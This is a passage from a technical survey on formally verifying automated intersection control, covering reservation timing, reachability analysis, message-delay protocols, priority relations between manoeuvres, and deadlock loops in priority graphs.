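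Slow communication requires extra space in the same way. A manager calculates a new speed for a car from the position in the car's request, but the car has moved on by the time the answer arrives. Khayatian calculates that, to cover this uncertainty, the manager must add a buffer equal to the worst round-trip delay multiplied by the top speed. Tests with one-tenth-scale model cars led Khayatian to set the limit for a normal exchange at 0.6 seconds. A full-size car at 10 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time, more than its own length.

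Khayatian avoids the buffer by fixing when the car acts. The car records the time of its request, and the manager tells it to change speed exactly one worst-case delay after that time. Until then the car holds its speed, so the manager can calculate where it will be. The actual delay then makes no difference, as long as it doesn't exceed the worst case and the clocks agree. If the car reaches a set line on the road before an answer arrives, it brakes and stops before the junction. In a later version, the manager assigns a time and speed of arrival instead of a speed to hold, so a car slowed by a gust of wind can catch up.

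### Lights that cars are able to obey

Loos and Platzer (2011), in *Safe Intersections*, proved that a crossing with traffic lights is safe in a hybrid-systems model, where computers make decisions at separate moments and cars move continuously in between. Keeping one of the two lights red at all times is not enough, because no car can stop for a light that turns red just in front of it. In their model, a light may change from yellow to red only if the approaching car has already passed it or is farther away than

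v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε),

where v is the car's speed, B its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest possible time between updates. In the worst case, the car accelerates for the whole time ε before its computer registers the yellow light, then brakes from the higher speed. With v = 10, B = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.5, in metres and seconds, the distance is 17.35 metres. Without any delay it would be 10 metres.

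The proof uses the invariant that whenever the light is red, the car is either past it or at least its braking distance away. The single-lane proof took 4,142 steps in the theorem prover KeYmaera, 9 of which needed a person. Loos and Platzer then modelled two crossing lanes with one car on each, and allowed each light to turn green only while the other was red.

Loos and Platzer's assumptions include accurate sensing, instantaneous braking and synchronised clocks, and they represent cars as points and lanes as lines. A point takes no time to cross a line, so the model has no clearance time. A light that followed their rule exactly could turn green for cross traffic while the rear of a real car was still in the junction. Loos and Platzer suggest adding a constant buffer for the size of cars and lanes. They also don't prove that cars will make progress, since a car in their model may stay stopped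 for ever.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same logic to existing driving software. It models a vehicle that follows waypoints under a controller from Autoware, an open-source system for automated driving. The model alternates between a control step and continuous motion any number of times, and the paper states both safety and liveness properties for it. A proof about the model applies to a vehicle only while the vehicle behaves like the model, so it is useful to monitor the vehicle during the drive as well.

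### Collisions between steps

A program that checks positions only at separate time steps can miss a collision. Suppose two 5-metre cars are travelling at 20 metres per second in lanes that cross at right angles, and the lanes overlap in a square 2 metres wide. At one step, the fronts of both cars are 5 metres short of the square. At the next step, one second later, the rears of both cars are 8 metres beyond it, so neither step shows a conflict. But both cars were in the square from 0.25 to 0.6 seconds after the first step. Shorter steps would catch this collision but not every collision, because two cars can be in the square together for an arbitrarily short time.

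Reachability analysis closes this gap by covering every state a vehicle could reach during a step, including at its end. If the areas that two vehicles could occupy never overlap, the vehicles cannot collide. The exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to compute, so many methods use a slightly larger set that contains it. This can cause false alarms but not missed collisions.

The analysis can also run backwards from a goal, such as the exit of the junction, to find all the states and times from which a vehicle can still reach it without breaking a rule. Engineers call this set a backward reachable tube. They can use it to check whether a car can meet its slot, since a car outside the tube can't.

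### Temporal logic trees

Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, use backward reachable tubes to check a junction's rules automatically. Vehicles plan in a fixed order, and each has to avoid only those before it. The requirement for vehicle j is

F gⱼ ∧ G cⱼ ∧ G ¬(dⱼ,₁ ∨ … ∨ dⱼ,ⱼ₋₁).

Here gⱼ means that the vehicle has reached its goal, cⱼ that it is obeying rules such as speed limits and lane directions, and dⱼ,ᵢ that it is in danger of colliding with the earlier vehicle i. As before, F means "eventually" and G means "always".

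A program turns this formula into a tree and works upwards from the leaves:

1. It replaces each of the basic statements g, c and d with the set of states and times at which the statement is true. A state consists of the vehicle's position, heading, steering angle and speed.
2. It replaces "and", "or" and "not" with the intersection, union and complement of sets.
3. For "eventually", it computes a backward reachable tube. For "always", it computes the states from which the vehicle can stay within the rules throughout.
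4. At the root, it obtains the set of states from which the vehicle can meet the whole requirement. If this set is empty, the requirement is not feasible.

The step for "and" can give a wrong answer if it is applied literally. If a car can reach its exit in time only by accelerating and can avoid another car only by braking, its state lies in both sets. But the car can't do both, so the state should not be in the result. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues solve this by recomputing the tube with the other car's danger zone as an obstacle from the start. They recompute only the period in which the vehicles could meet and compute the rest in advance.

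The method was tested on a simulated T-junction with three vehicles. The advance computation took between 13 and 16 seconds per vehicle on a graphics card. The computation that has to wait for the other vehicles' plans took 6.7 seconds for the second vehicle and 8.3 for the third. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 83 metres in 8.3 seconds, so it would have to send its request well before the junction.

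The guarantee has limits. The program works on a grid of about 2.3 million points, with headings roughly 12 degrees apart, so its sets are numerical approximations. The simulation also imposes a minimum speed of 0.4 metres per second to keep vehicles from blocking the road, so a car that makes an emergency stop breaks the rules that the other cars' plans depend on. The danger zones are also hard to size, because large zones make later vehicles wait unnecessarily and an earlier vehicle can easily stray out of a small one.

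A follow-up, *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), lets the designer control this trade-off. If the manager reserved every safe trajectory for a car, it would have to keep the road clear in case the car crossed very slowly. Instead, each car announces when it will enter, and the manager picks the earliest exit window of a set length, 2 seconds in the tests. A forward analysis from the entry and a backward analysis from the exit then reduce the reserved space to a narrow corridor. A shorter window frees more road for other cars, but if it is too short, no trajectory fits.

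With one fewer state variable, the computations at the time of the request took 1.2 to 2.6 seconds per vehicle. While a car crosses, the system also sends it the accelerations that will keep it inside its corridor. For example, a car standing still at one point in the test junction may not use any acceleration that would make it roll backwards. Calculating the permitted accelerations took less than 2 milliseconds on average.

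These methods show that a car with an accepted plan can get through within the planning period, but not that every car gets a plan. A car whose set is empty has to send another request, and neither paper proves that a later request will succeed.

### Late and lost messages

A reservation also depends on messages arriving, and a late message can be more dangerous than a lost one. *Delay-Aware Design, Analysis and Verification of Intelligent Intersection Management*, by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, starts from a simple protocol in which a car asks to cross and the manager confirms. If a confirmation to car V1 takes 4 seconds to arrive and the manager confirms V2 during that time, both cars have permission to enter, which is a safety failure. If the manager instead waits for V1 to respond before confirming any other car, and the message to V1 is lost, the manager waits forever, which is a liveness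 failure. A car whose request is lost also waits forever if it never asks again.

Zheng and colleagues add three time limits. No one may act on a message after a set period. A car that has received no confirmation sends a new request after a longer period. Each confirmation contains a window for entering the junction, and the manager waits for a third period before it schedules another car. The manager uses cameras or sensors in the road, rather than a message, to detect whether the car has entered.

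To verify the protocol, they modelled it in UPPAAL, a tool that checks networks of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. One automaton stands for the front car on each of the four approaches, others delay the messages, and another is the manager. UPPAAL explored all the reachable states and confirmed that the protocol works under three conditions:

- No message takes longer to arrive than its expiry period.
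- A car waits at least twice that period before it asks again, which leaves time for a request and an answer.
- The manager waits at least until the end of the entry window before it schedules another car.

Under these conditions, every car that sends a request eventually enters, and cars from different approaches are never in the junction together. When Zheng and colleagues broke the conditions, UPPAAL found deadlocks. The model has one lane per approach and leaves the cars to keep their own distance within a lane. The safety property is stricter than necessary, because it doesn't allow two cars from opposite directions in the junction together even if their paths don't cross.

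In the simulations, messages expired after 4 seconds and cars repeated their requests after 8. With these settings, a lost confirmation can hold up other cars, because the entry window stays open until 4 seconds after the car's expected arrival and the manager schedules no other car until then unless the first one cancels. At up to 0.5 cars per second in total, the protocol gave shorter journeys than a fixed traffic light with 31 seconds of green, except when traffic was heavy and equal from all sides. Journey times rose steeply as the message delay grew towards 2 seconds, especially in heavy traffic. Normal delays are well below a second, but jamming the radio signals could make them much longer, and the proof does not cover delays beyond the expiry period.

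### Enforcing timing on motorways

Some timing rules concern the distance between cars instead of a place on the road. In *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic*, Bischopink (2023) writes such rules in a timed version of multi-lane spatial logic. One example requires that whenever the gap between cars A and B is 21 units, it must be 15 units exactly 5 time units later. If both cars start at the same speed and B holds it, A can comply by accelerating steadily at 0.48 units, which closes the gap by ½ × 0.48 × 5² = 6 units.

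Bischopink's system enforces these rules while the cars drive. Each car computes which sequences of events would satisfy its rules over the next period and sends them to a roadside unit. The unit searches for a combination that all the cars can physically carry out together, then sends each car its actions. If no such combination exists, the cars can still avoid a collision because each has reserved enough space to stop.

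The hard part is determining whether a combination is physically possible. A car can change its acceleration any number of times, so a program that tries one change, then two, then three might never stop. Bischopink gives an algorithm that stops when another change no longer extends the range of times, distances and speeds that the cars can reach, but only sketches the proof that this works. The result covers finite sequences of events. For the timed logic as a whole, researchers so far have only a procedure that finds a solution if one exists but may run forever if none does.

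Even a guaranteed answer can take too long to compute. A car finds its acceptable sequences by translating its rules into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the rules, and then translating that automaton into a second one, which can be exponentially larger than the first. The roadside unit has to check combinations of the announced sequences, and five cars with ten sequences each produce 100,000 combinations. Bischopink had not yet implemented the system, so it is unknown whether it would be fast enough for a motorway.

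### The cost of checking every possibility

In the hybrid spatiotemporal logic of Tulcan and colleagues, a search always ends, but its cost depends on how many possible records of the traffic, or traces, the program has to examine. Checking one trace is cheap. The time grows with the length of the formula and the square of the length of the trace. But on a grid of w × h cells with m cars, the number of traces of up to n steps is

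Σ (wh)^(mk), for k from 1 to n.

Two cars on a 3 × 3 grid have 538,083 traces of up to three steps, and each further step multiplies the number of traces of the maximum length by 81.

Most of these traces are unrealistic because they let cars jump from any cell to any other. Tulcan and colleagues' fastest algorithm generates only traces that fit stated assumptions about movement. If each of the two cars can only stay where it is or move one cell forward, each further step multiplies the number of traces by at most 4 instead of 81, and the total falls to at most 1,701.

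The tests included a crossing where one road has priority. One car drives straight across, and the other stops whenever the cell ahead is occupied. The basic algorithm exceeded the ten-minute limit on the larger versions of this and most of the other driving scenarios. Even the fastest algorithm's search grows exponentially with the number of steps. A control loop in a moving car typically has a tenth of a second for each decision. As with Thielscher and Zhang's solver, a car that needs more steps than the program allows counts as never getting through.

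## Controls that say which manoeuvre gives way

A priority-based control ranks manoeuvres that could collide, so its designer first has to work out which ones those are.

Qiao defines manoeuvres at the middle level of the road model, where each junction is a single point. A connection is a pair (l, l′), in which l is a lane into the junction and l′ is a lane out of it that cars from l may take. The conflict relation Z is the set of pairs of connections (c, c′) on which two cars could collide if they crossed at the same time. Z is symmetric, so it contains (c′, c) whenever it contains (c, c′). Cars from the same lane never count as conflicting, so their drivers are responsible for keeping a distance between them.

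One example in the thesis is a T-junction for left-hand traffic. Each of its three approaches has two possible exits, which makes six connections. A car turning left out of the side road conflicts with a car going straight along the near side of the main road, because both end up in the same lane.

### Why a list of conflicts is not a rule

Forbidding conflicting connections from being in use at the same time would prevent collisions between them, but it would not determine which driver should wait. Because the conflict relation Z is symmetric, any reason for A to wait for B is also a reason for B to wait for A. If both wait, nobody crosses, and if each expects the other to wait, they crash. At the small junction with the blocks w, s, c, e and n, the flows in which A goes first and in which B goes first both satisfy Z. A priority relation selects one of these flows because it keeps only one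 of the pairs (c, c′) and (c′, c).

The open-source traffic simulator SUMO stores conflict and priority separately. For each connection, a field called "foes" lists the connections that conflict with it, and a field called "response" lists those it has to wait for. In an example from the documentation, connection 2 conflicts with connections 0 and 1 but waits only for connection 0, because connection 1 has lower priority than connection 2.

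Right of way exists only between road users who might get in each other's way, as *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) stresses. A car alone at a give-way sign, for example, does not have to give way to anyone.

### Ranking connections

Qiao's simplest control is a static priority graph Ψ, a set of ordered pairs in which (c, c′) means that connection c has priority over c′. Some of the thesis's printed formulas contain slips, so the definitions here follow its explanations. Ψ has to meet three conditions:

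- Antisymmetry: if Ψ contains (c, c′), it does not contain (c′, c).
- Transitivity: if c has priority over c′, and c′ over c″, then c has priority over c″.
- Completeness relative to Z: if c and c′ conflict, Ψ contains (c, c′) or (c′, c).

A car on the lower-ranking connection has to wait if it would otherwise cross at the same time as a car on the higher-ranking one. At the T-junction, a stop sign on the side road creates three ranks. Cars going straight along the main road or turning left off it rank first. Cars turning right off the main road or left out of the side road rank second, and cars turning right out of the side road rank last.

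Transitivity also ranks connections that do not conflict. The left and right turns off the main road both lead into the side road, and the left turn has priority. The right turn in has priority over the right turn out of the side road. By transitivity, the left turn in has priority over the right turn out, even though their paths never touch. Cars should therefore apply Ψ only to pairs that are also in Z. Otherwise a driver leaving the side road would have to wait for cars that are not in the way.

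A time-varying priority assigns one such graph to each moment. In Qiao's example, a cycle of length λ uses one graph until λ₁ and another for the rest of the cycle. This resembles a traffic light, but it never closes a connection. A car with low priority can go at any time if no car with higher priority is there, whereas a car at a red light has to wait even if the junction is empty. Like the function α, the definition includes no time for cars to clear the junction, so a car can lose its priority if the graph changes while it is halfway across.

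*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) combines fixed and changing priorities. The traffic rules set the initial priorities, and vehicles can then negotiate a different order of entry.

### Ranking vehicles

A control can also rank the cars themselves, whatever connections they use. In each round of Qiao's version of first come, first served, the control considers the front car in each lane and lets the one that arrived earliest go next. The car behind it takes its place in the following round.

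Bids can replace arrival times, so that the highest bidder wins each round. Suppose the front car in one lane bids 2 and the car behind it bids 10, while the only car in another lane bids 5. The car that bid 5 goes first, then the car that bid 2, and the car that bid 10 goes last because it was stuck behind a low bidder.

The algorithm does not use the conflict relation, so cars cross one at a time even when they could cross together. For a later simulation, Qiao let two cars on the same road cross together in opposite directions if they had arrived one after the other. While a car is in the middle of the junction, a third protocol, the "virtual roundabout", lets other cars on the same road enter regardless of when they arrived. A steady stream of cars on one road could therefore keep cars on the other waiting indefinitely.

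Qiao's algorithm also has no rule for cars that arrive at the same time. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, give a full set of tie-breakers. Their scheme is for junctions too quiet to justify an intersection manager. Each car broadcasts a claim, which contains its lane, its turn, its times of arrival and exit, its vehicle identification number and whether it is standing at the junction. Two claims conflict if the paths are incompatible and the time intervals overlap. The cars then apply the first of these rules that settles the matter:

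1. If both cars are moving, the one with the earlier exit time has priority.
2. If both have stopped, the one on the right has priority.
3. If neither is on the other's right, a car that is not turning has priority.
4. If there is still no answer, the car with the lower identification number has priority.

The last rule always gives a result, because no two cars have the same number. A stopped car also takes precedence over any moving car. As the paper defines it, this precedence applies even if the two cars' paths are compatible, so a single waiting car can prevent approaching cars from reserving a time to cross. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues observe that in heavier traffic almost every car has to stop before it can reserve, much as at an ordinary stop sign. They also point out that a selfish car could falsely report that it has stopped, and suggest spot checks at random junctions.

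### Ranking single moves

At the finest level of the road model, Qiao ranks arcs instead of whole crossings. A priority-based control is a function β : E → 2^E, where β(e) is the set of arcs to which a car on arc e must give way. It has two conditions:

1. If β(e) contains e′, then e and e′ end in the same block.
2. If β(e) contains e′, then β(e′) does not contain e.

A traffic flow complies with β if, whenever a car v sets off along an arc e into a block b, no other car v′ is in a block from which an arc in β(e) leads to b, unless that arc is not on the path of v′. Because of this exception, a driver doesn't have to wait for a car that is about to turn off, but does have to find out where the other car is going. Qiao's cars declare their paths, but *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) includes a case in which one car cannot be sure of the other's route.

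Suppose the road authority puts a give-way sign on the southern approach of the small junction. Then β(s, c) = {(w, c)}, and β is empty for every other arc. At time 1, A is in w and B is in s. B may not enter c, because A is in w and its path leads to c. At time 2, A moves into c and leaves w empty. B may then set off, and it enters c at time 3. The result is the flow "A goes first".

The sign gets B into c one step sooner than the six-step traffic light did, but it makes B's wait depend on A. If A hesitates in w for five steps, B waits five steps longer, whereas the light would still have let B go at time 3. If another car pulls into w each time one leaves, B never goes. If B had arrived at an empty junction one step before A, it could have crossed first without breaking the rule, because the sign imposes an order only when both cars are present.

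### Arcs that cross between blocks

Qiao's first condition works if paths can cross only inside a block. This is true of the thesis's four-way intersection, because no arc cuts a corner. In Thielscher and Zhang's irregular intersection, however, the arc from b15 to b9 crosses the arc from b6 to b16 between blocks. Two cars that use these arcs in the same step end up in different blocks and do not swap places, so neither of the basic rules against collisions applies.

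Thielscher and Zhang therefore define priority as a relation between any two arcs that start in different blocks. As in Qiao's definition, two arcs can't each have priority over the other. They translate the five give-way signs at their intersection into seven ordered pairs, one of which gives the arc from b15 to b9 priority over the arc from b6 to b16. They note that such a detail is hard to convey with road markings alone.

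This pair sets the order and is also the only thing that keeps the two cars apart. Thielscher and Zhang define no separate conflict relation and don't require every conflict to have a priority. If a designer forgets the pair, the rules allow both cars to move at once and collide. Forgetting a pair of arcs that end in the same block leaves only the order open, because the cars still can't enter that block together.

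The road authority can change priorities while traffic is moving. To shift a give-way sign from one approach to another, it deletes the old priority pair in one step and adds the reverse pair in the next, so neither approach has priority for one step. It cannot add the new pair first, because each approach would then have priority over the other.

### Yielding to the right

In countries that drive on the right, the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) requires a driver at an ordinary junction to give way to vehicles approaching from the right. This rule seems ideal for a priority relation. Countries that drive on the left may set their own rule.

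Suppose four cars reach a crossroads without signs, one from each direction, all going straight on. The driver from the south yields to the car from the east, which is on the right. East yields to north, north to west, and west to south. Let S, E, N and W stand for the four connections. Since the car with priority comes first in each pair, the rule requires Ψ to contain (E, S), (N, E), (W, N) and (S, W).

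These four pairs cannot all belong to a static priority graph:

1. Ψ contains (N, E) and (E, S), so by transitivity it contains (N, S).
2. Ψ contains (W, N) and now (N, S), so by transitivity it contains (W, S).
3. Ψ also contains (S, W), and antisymmetry forbids it to contain both (S, W) and (W, S).

Step 1 ranks north above south, although cars going straight on from north and south do not conflict. Requiring transitivity only for connections that conflict would avoid the contradiction, because the proof would fail at step 1. The graph would then accept the rule, but the four drivers would still be waiting for one another.

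In general, a list of priorities that covers every conflict fits into a static priority graph if and only if it contains no loop. A loop leads to a contradiction by transitivity, as above. If there is no loop, all the pairs that transitivity requires can be added without contradiction, because a contradiction would need a chain of priorities from a connection back to itself, which is a loop.

A time-varying priority still has the problem, because each of its graphs must meet the same conditions. But it can reverse a different pair in each phase, so no approach is always at a disadvantage.

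The arc-level definition accepts the loop. Let the crossroads have a single middle block c and four approach blocks s, e, n and w, and define

β(s, c) = {(e, c)}, β(e, c) = {(n, c)}, β(n, c) = {(w, c)}, β(w, c) = {(s, c)}.

All the arcs end in c, so the first condition holds. No two arcs give way to each other, so the second also holds. The second condition excludes loops of two arcs but not loops of three or more. When all four approaches are occupied, the cars deadlock because each has to wait for the next, and the only compliant flow is one in which no car moves. If there is no car from the west, the car from the north can go, then the one from the east, then the one from the south.

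The loop comes from the traffic rule itself, not from either definition. With the static graph, the designer can see the loop while there is still time to change the rule. With β, it may go unnoticed until four cars arrive together. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues keep the loop in their rule about stopped cars and use the lowest identification number to break it. They consider the situation exceedingly rare.

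Arrival times do not always prevent loops either. At an all-way stop, SUMO makes every connection yield to every conflicting one and uses arrival time to decide which car goes first. That works if the software can always determine which car arrived first. Foretellix's *Junction Behavior*, a manual for simulation software, describes a model in which one car counts as earlier than another only if it arrived at least a set interval before it. Cars that arrive closer together count as simultaneous, and each yields to the car on its right.

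Suppose the interval is half a second. A car from the south arrives at 0 seconds, one from the east at 0.4 and one from the north at 0.8. The northern car is turning left, and the others are going straight. The southern and eastern cars count as arriving simultaneously, so the southern car yields to the eastern one. The eastern and northern cars also count as arriving simultaneously, so the eastern car yields to the northern one. But the northern car arrived 0.8 seconds after the southern one, so it yields to the southern car, and all three wait. To prevent this, the software could treat arrival times as exact and break the remaining ties by a fixed order of vehicles.

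### When a car has to yield

So far, B has had to yield if A was in the block next to c. Other tests lead to different behaviour. Thielscher and Zhang use two tests in the same program. One forbids a car to use an arc while another car is waiting to use an arc with higher priority. The other only forbids the two cars to move along those arcs in the same step. The table shows what B may do at the small junction under three tests. In the last column, the western approach is longer, its blocks are 5 metres long and A is driving at 15 metres per second.

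| B yields if | A moves into c in this step | A is in w but does not move | A is still ten blocks from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is moving into c | B waits | B may go | B may go |
| A is in w on its way to c | B waits | B waits | B may go |
| A is due at c within 6 seconds | B waits | Depends on when A is likely to start | B waits |

If only moving cars count, B can use a step in which A hesitates, but it must be certain that A will not start. If waiting cars count too, B is safe from a sudden start but can get stuck behind a car that has broken down at the line.

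Neither test works at normal road speeds. A car at 15 metres per second crosses a 5-metre block in a third of a second. Under Qiao's definition, B may pull out when A is two blocks away, which leaves A at most 10 metres to stop. This is harmless in the model because cars there can stop instantly. A real car stopping from speed v within distance d needs a deceleration of v²/2d, which here is at least 15²/20 = 11.25 metres per second squared, and few cars can brake that hard.

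One remedy is to look further back along the road, so that B would have to wait if a car with priority could reach c within k steps. Qiao's definition is the case k = 1. A designer can base k on the critical gap, the shortest interval in the main traffic that a waiting driver will accept. PTV Group's *Node impedance calculation*, from the manual of a traffic-planning program, gives default gaps for right-hand traffic of 3.5 seconds for a left turn off the main road, 5.5 seconds for a right turn onto it and 6 seconds for driving straight across. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 90 metres, or 18 blocks, in 6 seconds, so k would be 18. The 5-metre car in the earlier clearance example took 5 seconds to cross a 20-metre junction from a standstill, so a 6-second gap would leave it one second to spare.

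Each car waiting behind the first needs a further 4 seconds to go straight across, so a 10-second gap is enough for two cars and a 14-second gap for three.

Under the United Nations convention, to give way means not to continue or resume a manoeuvre if this might compel other drivers to change direction or speed abruptly. Overheid.nl (2016), a Dutch government website, reproduces a version with practically the same wording. Under this definition, a driver who must give way may still pull out in front of another car if its driver needs only to slow down gently, and has no reason to wait for a car that is going to stay where it is.

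"Abruptly" doesn't specify a deceleration, so a programmer has to choose a limit. Suppose it is 3 metres per second squared. If A is travelling at 15 metres per second, it can stop within 15²/6 = 37.5 metres, a distance it would cover in 2.5 seconds without braking. If A is further away than that, B may go. Under the 6-second gap rule, B would have to wait until A was more than 90 metres away or had passed. Both are reasonable ways to encode "give way", but when A is between 37.5 and 90 metres away, only the deceleration limit allows B to go.

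A car that has to yield must also start braking in time. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines two relevant quantities. The time-to-violation is the moment when a planned movement would first break a rule. The time-to-comply is the last moment before then when the car can still switch to a movement that obeys the rule. Suppose B is 20 metres from the give-way line, is travelling at 10 metres per second, and would break the rule by crossing the line. It would reach the line in 2 seconds, which is the time-to-violation. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within 1 second, which is the time-to-comply.

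Lin and colleagues' method keeps to the original plan until the time-to-comply. This avoids needless braking if A turns off or slows down, but a driver on the main road who sees B approach at full speed may not trust it to stop. In SUMO's *Intersections*, a car without priority instead prepares to brake as it approaches. At a set distance from the junction, it checks for conflicting traffic and either brakes or accelerates across.

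### Cars already in the junction

Priority lets a driver enter first, but it does not entitle the driver to hit a car that is already there. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* states this principle as "right of way is given, not taken". It discusses a car that is stuck in a junction while its light is red. If a second car has a green light and enough room to brake, the model requires it to brake.

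In the block model, if A stalls in c, β no longer holds B back, but the rule of one car per block still does, as it did at the green light. A static priority graph lacks this safeguard because it treats the whole junction as a point and contains no positions. It needs an extra rule that no car may start to cross while another is on a conflicting connection.

Programmers can overlook this. TIER IV, which develops automated driving software, describes a correction to its simulated traffic. Previously, a car with priority drove on even if another car had wrongly passed its stopping point and was in the junction. Now the car with priority checks for this and lets the other car clear the junction.

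A driver turning left in right-hand traffic often moves to the middle of the junction and waits there for oncoming cars to pass. SUMO represents this by splitting the path through the junction into two lanes with a waiting point between them. The driver can then pass the first stop line before the way is clear and yield at the waiting point instead. The arc-level definition also allows this because each arc has its own priorities, but a static priority graph ranks the crossing as a whole.

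The United Nations convention limits this kind of waiting. Even with a green light, a driver must not enter a junction if traffic is so dense that the car will probably have to stop there and block cross traffic.

### Priority between rules

In traffic law, "priority" can also mean the ranking of the rules themselves. Under the convention, instructions from an authorised official, such as a police officer directing traffic, override everything else. Traffic lights override priority signs, and signs override the general rules, which include yielding to the right.

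At the small junction, priority between manoeuvres is the order in which A and B go, and priority between rules determines which rule sets that order. A comes from the west and has B on its right, so without any signs B goes first. If the southern approach has a give-way sign, the sign overrides the general rule and A goes first. If there is also a traffic light, red for A and green for B, B goes first again, unless a police officer waves A through.

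Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, take a similar approach to German law and distinguish junctions with signals, with signs and with neither. Ranking rules is also useful away from junctions. Schwammberger and Alves mention a formalisation of Queensland's overtaking rules that sets priorities among the rules to deal with exceptions and conflicts.

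An automated car has to perceive the signals correctly before it can tell which rule applies. In Foretellix's model, a car that can't determine the state of a traffic light treats it as switched off and ignores it. This is correct if the light is broken, but if the light is working and only the car's camera has failed, the car will follow the signs or the general rule while everyone else obeys the light.

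Ranking the rules can't remove a loop in which each manoeuvre has to give way to another. Such a loop can occur when three cars arrive together at a T-junction without signs, in a country where people drive on the right. The junction has arms to the west, east and south. The car from the west is going straight on, and the cars from the south and east are turning left. The western car yields to the southern one, which is on its right, and the southern car yields to the eastern one for the same reason. The convention requires the eastern car, which is turning across oncoming traffic, to let the western car pass, so all three have to wait.

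The loop here appears only when cars must yield both to the right and to oncoming traffic. Yielding to the right causes no loop on its own, because the eastern car has nobody on its right. Ranking one rule above the other doesn't remove the loop, because no pair of cars is subject to both. To get the traffic moving, the designer has to reverse one of the three priorities or add a tie-breaker between individual cars.

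## The order between vehicles as a graph, and how it can deadlock

A tie-breaker between individual cars changes their order without changing the rule about lanes. To study such orders, researchers draw a graph in which a link from car A to car B, called a constraint arc, means that A must use a shared piece of road before B does. Constraint arcs are unrelated to the arcs of the road graph, which join one block to the next.

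### From lanes to cars

At the small junction with the blocks w, s, c, e and n, the give-way sign ranks the western approach above the southern one. Suppose A is ahead of C in the western queue and B is ahead of D in the southern one. If the sign applies to all four cars, it produces the constraint arcs A → B, A → D, C → B and C → D. Cars in the same lane cannot overtake each other, which adds A → C and B → D. Only the order A, C, B, D satisfies all six arcs.

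A rule about lanes can be free of loops and still produce a loop between cars. Suppose that, in right-hand traffic, cars going straight have priority over oncoming cars turning left. In the single lane from the west, W1 is turning left and W2, behind it, is going straight. In the lane from the east, E1 and E2 are arranged the same way. The rule gives W2 → E1 and E2 → W1, and the queues give W1 → W2 and E1 → E2. These arcs form the loop W1 → W2 → E1 → E2 → W1, so no car may go first.

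Human drivers avoid this because they don't wait for a car that is stuck behind another. A programmer has to write that exception into the rule, for instance by applying the rule only to the front car in each lane, as Qiao's auction does. If the auction ranked every car by its bid, the car that bid 10 would have to go before the car that bid 2 in front of it.

### The region that an order forbids

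*Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (Gregoire, 2014) gives constraint arcs a geometric meaning. Each vehicle follows a fixed path and never reverses, so a single number describes its position along the path. The positions of two vehicles can then be plotted as a point on a plane.

Suppose cars A and B are each 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, and their paths cross at right angles, sharing a square 2 metres wide. Let x_A and x_B be the distances of the cars' fronts beyond the near edge of this square, with negative values before the edge. A car has cleared the square once its front is 7 metres past the near edge. The cars collide if x_A and x_B are both between 0 and 7.

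On the plane, this collision region is a square. As the cars drive, their point moves to the right and upwards, never back, and has to pass the square on one side or the other. If A goes first, it passes below. The priority "A before B" therefore forbids more than collisions. It forbids every position with

x_A < 7 and x_B > 0,

because B may not enter until A has cleared the square. In general, one obtains the forbidden region by taking every collision position and adding all the positions with A further back or B further forward.

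Gregoire's priority graph contains one arc for each pair of cars that could collide. He proves that if two collision-free crossings have the same priority graph, one can be changed gradually into the other without causing a collision. This is impossible if their graphs differ. The graph therefore specifies which car in each pair goes first, but not the cars' speeds. With n cars there are at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are at most 2^(n(n − 1)/2) graphs. Four cars that all conflict have 64 possible graphs, and 24 of them have no loops, one for each order in which the four cars can cross.

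A control law then has to keep the cars out of the forbidden region. *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection* (Qian, Gregoire and colleagues, 2014) uses a worst-case test. Before each control step, a car checks whether the order would still hold if it accelerated for one more step and then braked fully, while every car ahead of it in the order braked fully from now on. If not, it brakes at once. Because the test allows for sudden braking, any car can brake at any time, for example for a pedestrian, without causing a collision.

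### When a loop stops the traffic

Every priority graph without a loop is feasible, meaning that all the cars can get through while respecting it. Gregoire proves this by noting that, without a loop, the cars can be listed so that every arc points from an earlier car to a later one. They can then cross one at a time in that order.

A loop of priorities causes deadlock if three cars share a single square and A must go before B, B before C, and C before A, because no car may enter first. The same loop can be harmless if the paths cross in different places. Suppose A crosses B's path and then C's, B crosses C's and then A's, and C crosses A's and then B's. Each car then has priority at its first crossing and must yield at its second. If there is room to stop between the crossings, each car can drive through the first, wait for the other car to clear the second, and continue.

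Under Gregoire's test, a priority graph is feasible if and only if no loop in it has a set of positions that lies in the forbidden regions of all the loop's arcs at once. Such a set of positions, x*, would trap the cars. Every car in the loop starts behind its position in x*, and to get through, one of them has to be the first to reach its own position. At that moment the car with priority over it is still at or behind its position in x*, so the pair is in the forbidden region.

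For the three crossings, let d be the distance along each path from the near edge of a car's first square to the near edge of its second. Measuring each position from the car's own first square, the three arcs forbid

- x_A < 7 and x_B > d,
- x_B < 7 and x_C > d,
- x_C < 7 and x_A > d.

All three can hold at once only if every position is between d and 7, which is impossible if d is at least 7. With squares 2 metres wide, a d of at least 7 metres leaves a gap of at least 5 metres, or one car length. If d is 9 metres, the gap is 7 metres, and a car in the middle has 1 metre to spare at each end. Gregoire's formula for the safety margin gives the same value, (9 − 7)/2 = 1.

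He also proves that if a priority graph is feasible, cars that respect it can never deadlock, wherever they are on their paths. The system that assigns the priorities can therefore rule out deadlock before the cars enter the junction, as long as every car keeps moving when it is allowed to.

### An order for each zone

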